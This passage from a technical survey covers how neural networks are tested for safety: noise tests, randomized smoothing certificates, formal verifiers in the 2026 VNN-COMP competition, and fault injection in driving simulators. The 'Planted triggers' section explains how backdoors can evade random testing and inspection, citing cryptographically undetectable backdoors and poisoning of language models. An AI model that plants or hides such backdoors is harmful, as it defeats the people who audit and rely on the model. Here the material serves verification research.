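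Fawzi and colleagues did not compute κ for real networks because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Their theorem also assumes a smooth boundary. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and no ball can touch a crease from the inner side. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover ReLU networks, and the case for applying it to them depends on measurements.

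Those measurements agree closely with the formula. The researchers tested LeNet, a small network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on photographs from ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation in all directions and the smallest within m random ones, with m between d and d/100. The average ratio of the second length to the first was between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/m) in every case. Slices through the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where boundaries between different pairs of labels met. The measurements stop at m = d/100, so they support the semi-random result more directly than the result for a single random direction.

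In one demonstration, researchers allowed only perturbations made of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and still found one too small to see that made a network label a photograph as a pineapple.

### What an error rate under noise reveals

If noise rarely crosses even a nearby boundary, then a network that does make errors under noise probably has a boundary very close by. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this argument to link the two kinds of robustness. For a linear classifier, the error rate μ under Gaussian noise determines the distance from the image to the nearest error:

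D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 5.54, more than 20 times as far away.

To check this formula on deep networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the linear prediction. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are no closer than one should expect from the networks' error rates under noise.

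The formula is less reliable for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the prediction.

Part of the argument holds for any network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The errors are as far away as this limit allows when the boundary is flat, and closer when it has any other shape. These distances are measured from the noisy copies, not from the original image.

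It also gives only an upper limit on the distance to an error. A tester who sees no errors wants a lower limit, which requires an assumption about the boundary. If the boundary is flat and 100,000 tests pass, then by the 3/N rule μ is below 0.00003 with 95% confidence, so the nearest error is at least 4σ away. Without the assumption, an error region as small as the spike in the three-ReLU network could lie right next to the image and hardly affect μ.

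Noise tests are therefore most informative when the noise is strong enough to cause errors. A tester can raise σ until the network starts to fail, then use the formula to estimate how close the nearest error is. With 100,000 tests and a flat boundary, errors are likely to appear if D is below about 4σ. The tester can't raise σ indefinitely, because very strong noise makes the image unrecognisable, and the original label is then no longer correct.

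A simple noise test can expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published adversarial defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had only made errors harder for standard searches to find, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. However, one network for handwritten digits had become more resistant to small adversarial perturbations without becoming more accurate under noise, so failing the noise test does not always mean a defence is bad.

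Ordinary test errors are a poor guide to where adversarial errors lie. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial image task with a known boundary between the classes. When they approximated training on unlimited data, the ordinary errors lay near this boundary, on images that people also find difficult, but adversarial errors lay almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the adversarial search to images that the task could actually produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

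### Randomized smoothing: a certificate from noise

A random-noise test gives no lower limit on the distance to an error, but changing the classifier can provide one. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing network f. To classify an image, g adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can be perturbed without changing the label g returns.

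Their procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then runs f on 100,000 new copies and counts how many receive that label. From the count, it calculates a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence. If p is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it certifies that g gives the same label to every image within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

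A share of 90% gives a radius of 1.28σ, and a share of 99% gives 2.33σ. With a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can be larger.

The proof considers the worst network consistent with the vote. If an attacker moves the image by a distance s, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all networks that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the label loses the most votes in one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. For that network, the label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than R. Ford and colleagues' formula also uses a flat boundary, but here that boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for any network f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further information about f.

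The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A million copies would raise this to only 4.35σ. A larger σ gives larger radii but makes the noisy images harder to classify. The table shows this trade-off for Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, which they evaluated on 500 images.

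| Noise level σ | Correct on unchanged images | Certified radius | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one colour value by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The certificate covers g but does not extend to f, as the spike network shows. Suppose f returns "failure" wherever the spike is above 0.5, an interval one millionth of a unit wide, and "safe" everywhere else. With σ = 0.01, a noisy copy lands in that interval with a probability of at most 0.00004, even if the original input is at the spike's centre. The vote is therefore "safe" for every input, and g can receive a correct certificate everywhere, but f still fails at the spike. A manufacturer who certifies g and installs f has no certificate for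 the installed network.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends the method to predictors with random outputs, lists this as a key limitation. The method is unsuitable when the smoothed predictor must behave exactly like the original, as in a physics simulation.

Each certificate is also statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a batch of 1,000 could contain one false certificate on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this risk rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute. In use, g also has to take a vote on every image, and it abstains when the vote is too close, which an attacker can make happen more often. With σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% limit on wrong results, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, and on 1%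 with 10,000.

### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, also stress that f usually needs training on noisy images, because an ordinary network's votes are too scattered to give a useful radius. Their alternative runs the network once, estimates how noise would affect its output, and draws the samples from that estimate. It was up to 494 times as fast on small computers. However, it treats part of the network as linear near the image, so the radius depends on how accurate that approximation is as well as on the number of samples.

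Another way to avoid retraining is to clean the noisy copies before f classifies them. Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, do this well. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that such a model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the cleaned images differ from the images f was trained on. Training f on the most harmful of these errors increased the share of images they could certify.

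A single noise level σ also doesn't work well at both small and large radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image, and proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. On ImageNet, this improved results by 8.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.1% at a radius of 1.0. The second network added about 60% to the computation.

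Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certify each image with one run instead of 1,950, after calibrating a simple acceptance rule on sample images. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, their rule certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It guarantees only that, on average, an attacker can change the labels of at most 5% of future images without the rule rejecting them. Like the conformal certificate, it guarantees nothing about a particular image, and it requires the original images to come from the same source as the calibration images.

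### Other noise, blur, fog and rotation

Passing a test with one kind of noise is weak evidence that a network can handle other changes. The line classifier above withstood Gaussian noise almost every time but failed when the whole image became slightly darker. Independent pixel noise mostly cancels out, whereas fog, blur and low contrast change many pixels in a coordinated way, so their effects can add up. These coordinated changes also tend to be large. Darkening a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by 1% of the full brightness range is a change of length 3.9, which exceeds the largest radius in the table.

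Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how well robustness carries over from one distortion to another. They trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at about chance level (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

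More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight image types, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the types they trained on but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. In a separate comparison, people also handled blur and rotation clearly better than three standard networks.

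Training with noise can make a network worse at handling other distortions. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, which raised its average accuracy under that noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in simulated fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the same network classified 57% of images correctly. Saving the noisy images as JPEG files reduced this to 10%, although the compression changes are hard for people to see. A tester who adds noise in memory can therefore get a very different result from one who loads noisy images from JPEG files.

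*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to other measures of perturbation size and to geometric transformations. These extensions allow more kinds of certificates, but a certificate for small rotations, for example, still does not cover fog.

### Planted triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that random inputs almost never contain. The earlier example required an exact match to a patch of 16 grey pixels. Suppose instead that each pixel may be off by up to 10 of its 256 shades, and that the four-by-four patch works in any of the 841 positions in a 32-by-32 image. A random pixel then matches with probability 21/256, and all 16 match with probability 4 × 10^−18. Over all positions, the chance is at most about 3.5 × 10^−15 per image. At 10,000 random images a second, a tester would wait about 900 years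 for the first image containing the trigger.

Adding noise to ordinary images may be even less effective. If no pixel can change by more than 8 shades, the trigger cannot appear unless the image already contains something very similar. More generally, if a trigger depends on k independent yes-or-no conditions, each with an even chance of being met, a random input meets all of them with probability 2^−k. Each additional condition doubles the number of tests the tester needs.

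*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that cleverer tests may not help either. In its setting, a dishonest supplier trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get whatever output they want by slightly changing any input. In one of the paper's examples, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. The bank can confirm the classifier's accuracy on sample applications and still not notice that certain tiny changes to an application guarantee a loan.

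The theorem applies to every classifier when the inspector can only run the model. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can run both. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors in two types of model can be undetectable even to an inspector who can also read the weights and training data. One type uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer and random weights. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model of either type from an honestly trained one, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This part of the theorem does not cover the deep networks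 in vehicles.

The result also matters for formal verification. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in them, the backdoored classifier would look robust even though every input had an adversarial perturbation. A sound verifier would never certify that classifier. If the verifier were also efficient, it could not reliably certify the honestly trained classifier either, because the difference in its answers would make the backdoor detectable.

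Smoothing can neutralise some backdoors without detecting them, because the noise can drown out a small trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this defence requires a known limit on the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows what noise the defender will add can design a trigger that survives it.

Some backdoors lack this cryptographic protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko proved that a defender who can read the weights needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, and experiments on four language models supported this. The result does not apply to the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues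 describe. It also requires the defender to already have inputs that contain the trigger, which random tests are unlikely to supply.

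## Experiments on single networks: random sampling against formal verification

If a network is small enough, researchers can run random tests and a formal verifier on the same properties and compare the answers. Webb and colleagues did this on CollisionDetection, a public benchmark whose network uses six numbers describing the paths of two cars to predict whether the cars will collide. Formal verifiers can settle all 500 of the benchmark's properties, of which 328 hold and 172 have a counterexample.

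For each property, the researchers drew 10 billion inputs uniformly from the allowed set. They found counterexamples to 164 of the false properties but none to the other eight, the same result they would get for a true property.

By the 3/N rule, a tester could say with 95% confidence that each of those eight properties has a violation probability below 3 in 10 billion. That bound may well be correct, but each property is still false, and a verifier can supply an input that violates it. If a network has six inputs and the failing region spans a fiftieth of each input's range, 10 billion random draws would miss the region slightly more than half the time.

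### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues' method, adaptive multi-level splitting, found counterexamples to all 172 false properties. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the 10 billion draws. The method uses the margin, which rises as an input gets closer to violating the property and reaches zero when the input violates it.

The program starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 with the highest margins. The lowest margin among these becomes the first level. The program copies the kept inputs until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy's margin below the level. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the level, and the program then repeats the procedure. Each round reaches a region about a tenth as probable as the last. If 40% of the inputs violate the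 property after nine rounds, the estimated violation probability is 0.1^9 × 0.4, or 4 in 10 billion. By then the program has run the network about 90 million times, less than a hundredth of the number of plain draws.

If the property holds, this climb would never end, so Webb and colleagues set a floor. The program reports a probability of zero once its estimate drops below that floor, which in one experiment was e^−250, or about 3 × 10^−109. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

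Webb and colleagues say the method can fail when counterexamples fill a share of the input set that is below the floor or exactly zero. They advise against relying on it when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the distance to the nearest counterexample then matters more than how common counterexamples are. The estimate is also unbiased only if the random steps explore each region fully and the margins vary continuously. The spike network, on which splitting fails, violates the second condition.

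In the SAT ReLU benchmark, counterexamples make up a share of exactly zero of the input space. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the benchmark's 100 networks from logic puzzles. Each input represents a yes-or-no variable but can take any value from 0 to 1. A counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1 and solve the puzzle. Half of the puzzles have a solution, so 50 networks have a counterexample and violate the property being checked. But a uniform draw from the real numbers between 0 and 1 has zero probability of landing on either endpoint, so the violation probability is zero for all 100 networks. Four verifiers in the 2026 competition classified all 100 correctly.

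### How a verifier covers every input

A verifier can check every input because it reasons about whole sets of inputs. A ReLU unit is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce those states. Checking a property on those inputs is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. If the verifier does this for every combination of states, it has covered every input.

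The spike network has three units and therefore eight combinations of active and inactive units. Four of these are impossible. For example, the second unit cannot be active while the first is inactive. The other four correspond to the four straight pieces of the function. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and about 2 × 10^90 combinations, too many for a verifier to check one by one.

Bound propagation avoids most of that work. The verifier starts with the allowed range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. The final range is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce. If every value in that range satisfies the property, the proof is complete without case splitting.

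However, the calculated range may be far too wide. Suppose the spike is 0.4 high and starts at a = 0.5, and the property is "f(x) is at most 0.5". Each of the three units has a range from 0 to about 0.5. The last layer multiplies these by very large weights, so the calculated output range runs from about −400,000 to 400,000, although the true range is 0 to 0.4. This happens because the calculation allows the three units to vary independently, although they all depend on the same x.

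Newer verifiers lose less of this information because they bound each unit's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a unit's sum z is between −1 and 1, its output is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts α for each unit to make the final bound as tight as it can, and it processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

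Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole input set. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two, by fixing the state of one unit or halving the range of one input, and bounds each part separately. The bounds get tighter as the parts get smaller. The verifier drops every part it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. In the spike network, splitting on the three units leaves the four straight pieces, none of which rises above 0.4, which proves the property.

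The process ends when the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown". Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, since finding one makes the proof attempt unnecessary.

### The aircraft networks, 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex made the ACAS Xu networks the standard test for verifiers in 2017. It extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, so that it could leave undecided whether each ReLU unit was active or inactive and check the two cases separately only when necessary. Some properties took seconds to check, others took days, and some runs never finished.

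The competition still uses these networks. Tools must check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. In 2026, they had 116 seconds for each question. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs. Part of the gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware, because most of the leading tools run on graphics processors.

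### A leukaemia classifier and whole percentages

A small medical example shows that a proof covers only the set of inputs the analyst specified. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) studied a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia using measurements of five genes. The network has one hidden layer of 20 units. They trained it on 38 samples, and it correctly classified 32 of 34 test samples.

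The researchers translated the network into the language of a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach for one that breaks a property. They then added noise to the gene measurements, starting with a large amount and reducing it until the model checker could find no noise that changed the label of a correctly classified test sample. This happened at 11% noise in either direction. Above that level, a few samples changed label easily, while others kept their labels even with 50% noise.

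About 70% of the training samples had the same type of leukaemia, and the counterexamples showed that noise was more likely to make the network misclassify samples of the other type. None of the counterexamples involved an increase in one particular gene's measurement.

However, the noise could take only whole-percentage values. There are 23 of these from −11% to 11%, so five genes give 23^5, or about 6.4 million, noisy versions of each sample, and about 206 million for all 32. Testing 10,000 a second would cover them all in less than six hours and reach the same conclusion without a model checker. Neither method covers fractional values such as 3.5%, which real measurement errors can take. The verifiers used on ACAS Xu treat each input as a continuous range, which would close this gap for so small a network. Even then, the result would apply only to the 32 samples and not to new patients.

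### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The competition is the broadest test of what formal verification can handle. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also settled all 245 instances in a smaller second track. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 92% of the main track. PyRAT was third with 79%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

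| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 12,000 | 60 | 14 | 45 | 98.3% |
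| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet α,β-CROWN neither proved nor disproved more than a third of their instances. Their layers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that a simple method could prove.

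These percentages therefore depend heavily on how the benchmark designers chose the instances. They pick properties and time limits that fit a budget of about six hours per benchmark, and several filter out easy cases. A manufacturer should not expect a verifier to settle 94% of its own properties.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran a less selective test before the competition. He took six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%, and on 14% for the worst network. The networks themselves were a bigger limitation than the timeouts. One labelled 57% of its images correctly, and the verifier could prove for 35% of its images that the label was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

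### Sampling tools that answer "holds"

The competition also allows a direct comparison with tools that rely on sampling. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) presents one that estimates the range of a network's outputs. For an ACAS Xu network, the tool draws 100 inputs, spread evenly over the allowed ranges, then uses local optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further. A theorem prover checks whether any output within the estimated range could break the property. If none could, the tool returns "holds".

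The theorem prover's step is valid, but the range comes from a sample and may be too narrow. On the spike network, all 100 draws would almost certainly return 0. Local optimisation would have no slope to follow, so the estimated range would contain only 0 and the tool would return "holds". Das ran the tool on 50 ACAS Xu questions and got 20 "holds", 15 counterexamples and 15 "unknown" results in a little over five minutes.

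Das entered a successor, SobolBox, in the 2026 competition. It searches more thoroughly, but its "holds" answers still rest on an estimated range, and its description in the competition report calls them "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu it gave 115 "holds" answers and 42 counterexamples, all correct. Across the main track the organisers accepted 204 of its "holds" answers, 203 of them for networks with two to five inputs, where a good search is usually right.

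SobolBox did much worse with more inputs. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, it found 203 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 662 and gave no "holds" answers. It also lost points on two instances from a benchmark of image generators with five inputs, where at least 12 of the 21 properties are false and SobolBox found counterexamples to ten. Answering "holds" for two of the false properties it missed would explain the penalties, but an invalid counterexample carries the same penalty, so the scores do not show which error occurred.

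The scoring cannot catch every false "holds" either. For most instances the organisers do not know the true answer, so they accept "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer instances, although no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed every instance for which they could find a counterexample, so other tools were unlikely to contradict ACT. Its answers may be right, but ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and its score on the transformers is weak evidence that it proved anything there.

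### Hidden counterexamples and wrong answers

SoundnessBench is designed to expose such errors. Some of its 60 properties were built around counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7.

SuperSimple, a basic tool that Kaulen wrote as a baseline, runs a standard gradient-based search for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property using bound propagation without splitting. Its search found none of the counterexamples in SoundnessBench. Its bounds could not prove the false properties either, so it returned no verdict on them and lost no points. A tester who treated the failed search as a pass would have approved at least 45 false properties, even though the search was much better directed than random noise.

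Verifiers also make mistakes. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The other seven tools that made errors gave 180 wrong answers in total.

A false "holds" is more dangerous than an invalid counterexample. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but a false "holds" can go unnoticed, just as a fault can after a passed test. One remedy is for verifiers to write out their proofs in full, so that a much simpler program can check them. The competition does not yet require this, but Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal.

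### Hard cases, rounding and narrow properties

Even a verifier without bugs will fail to settle some properties. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The SAT ReLU networks illustrate this, because a verifier that settled all such networks quickly would also solve every SAT puzzle quickly. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units can switch state, which makes the same property harder to prove. Random tests do not have this problem, because the time each one takes depends only on how long the network takes to run.

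Another limit is that rounding, which Szász and colleagues' networks exploited to mislead verifiers, can also remove a counterexample that exists in exact arithmetic. Single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart. If the failing interval of a spike network were narrower than that, it could fit between two neighbouring numbers. The property would then be false in exact arithmetic, but no input the computer can represent would violate it.

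The competition's organisers have changed what counts as a counterexample in such borderline cases. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed set, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it, both correctly under the rules. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the fixed software also rounds, so the result could still differ on another machine. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

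The most important limit for a manufacturer is that a proved property can guarantee much less than safety. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" does not receive the highest score when another aircraft is distant and much slower. ACAS Xu selects the option with the lowest score, so proving this property shows only that "clear of conflict" is not the least favoured of the five options.

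Other benchmarks have similar gaps. One set of properties for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. An object detector passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still finds the object, whatever the other boxes contain. A benchmark on the stability of a small drone replaces the laws of motion with a second network trained to imitate them, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate. In the sentence benchmark, a proof covers a region around the numerical encodings of known rewordings of a sentence, but a user may choose a wording whose encoding falls outside it. These properties are sensible things to prove, but someone still has to argue that together they make the product safe.

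### Measuring how much of the input set fails

Several methods measure the share of the input set that breaks a property, and they differ in how strong a guarantee they give.

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) use sampling to decide whether the share of inputs that violate a property is below a chosen threshold. The user sets the permitted error and the confidence. Estimating the share directly with an error of 0.001 and 99% confidence needs about 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image classifier. Their tool, PROVERO, reduces the number of samples by running a series of smaller tests, and needs only the ability to run the network. They call its answers sound, meaning only that the stated confidence is correct.

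They also point out that the violating share and the distance to the nearest error can rank two networks differently. For example, one network may have its nearest error further from an image but mislabel most of the surrounding region, while another has an error very close by but is right almost everywhere else. The second is the better base for randomized smoothing, which depends on a majority vote, even though the first is harder to fool with a small change.

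In principle, unsafe inputs can be counted exactly. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs that each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which makes 10,201 combinations. The program uses a verifier to check whether the region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. Once every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the program adds up the unsafe pieces, which in the example contain 8,951 combinations, or 87.7%.

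They proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as verification and probably much harder. In practice, for networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, an exact count took three to four hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five.

Their alternative, CountingProVe, cuts the region so that roughly equal numbers of sampled violations lie on each side, picks a side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. It then scales the count up to the whole region and reduces it slightly as a safety factor. Any one estimate can easily be too high, so the program uses the lowest of 350 as its lower limit, and the chance that all of them are too high is less than 1%. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper limit. For one ACAS Xu network, the limits on the share of inputs that break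 property 2 were 2.35% and 5.22%, after four hours of computing. The random choices affect only the confidence, and poor cuts widen the interval without making it wrong more often.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe output. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, which makes the probability of any box of inputs easy to calculate. The program divides the input space into boxes, always splitting the most probable undecided box next, and uses bound propagation to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower limit, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is the upper limit. Random samples help the program choose cuts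 that follow the border between safe and unsafe inputs, but an unlucky sample only makes the interval between the limits wider.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the resulting intervals were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide, and each took at most six and a half minutes to compute. A simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish within two hours on any of them. For network 2-2, the safe probability is between 92.4% and 99.2%, so the network provably breaks the property with a probability of at least 0.8%. For network 1-6, the interval is 98.5% to 100%, which leaves open whether the property holds.

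Das's 2025 sampling tool had returned "holds" for property 2 on network 4-1, but Li and colleagues found boxes with a total probability of 0.000047 in which every input is unsafe. If both tested the same property over the same input ranges, the tool's result was wrong. A hundred draws from the normal distribution would have had only about a 0.5% chance of landing in one of those boxes.

The method becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows, because the border between safe and unsafe inputs passes through far more boxes. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%. A camera image has thousands of inputs, so dividing its input space into boxes this way is infeasible.

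## Experiments inside simulators: random tests against directed search

A complete driving system combines cameras, several neural networks and conventional control software, and is far too large for current verifiers. Developers can still test it in a simulator, where directed search uses earlier results or a model of the system to steer tests towards failures. In experiments, directed search usually finds many more failures than random testing, but how many more depends heavily on what the researchers count.

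### DriveFI: faults in two driving systems

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, with DriveFI, a fault injection tool they built. DriveAV drove three motorway scenarios and Apollo drove three urban ones, each in its own simulator. Each Apollo scenario has 2,400 scenes, where a scene is one camera frame. Without injected faults, neither system caused a hazard in 50 runs of each scenario.

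DriveFI measures safety as the free distance in front of the car minus its stopping distance at the hardest comfortable braking. For a car driving straight at speed v and braking at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is v²/2a. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If 42 metres are free, the measure is +2 metres and the car is safe. If a fault then raises the speed to 21 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to 44.1 metres and the measure falls to −2.1 metres. The tool does the same calculation sideways, with the edges of the lane as obstacles.

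The researchers used two main kinds of fault. One flips one or two bits in the result of an instruction on the graphics processor, as a brief hardware error might. The other overwrites the output of a software module in one of 41 ways, such as setting the brake command to its maximum, doubling a measured speed, or making a detected obstacle disappear. A fault can last for one frame or for 10 to 100 consecutive frames. For single-frame output faults, 41 types and 2,400 scenes give 98,400 possibilities per Apollo scenario. Simulating them all at nine minutes a run would take 615 days.

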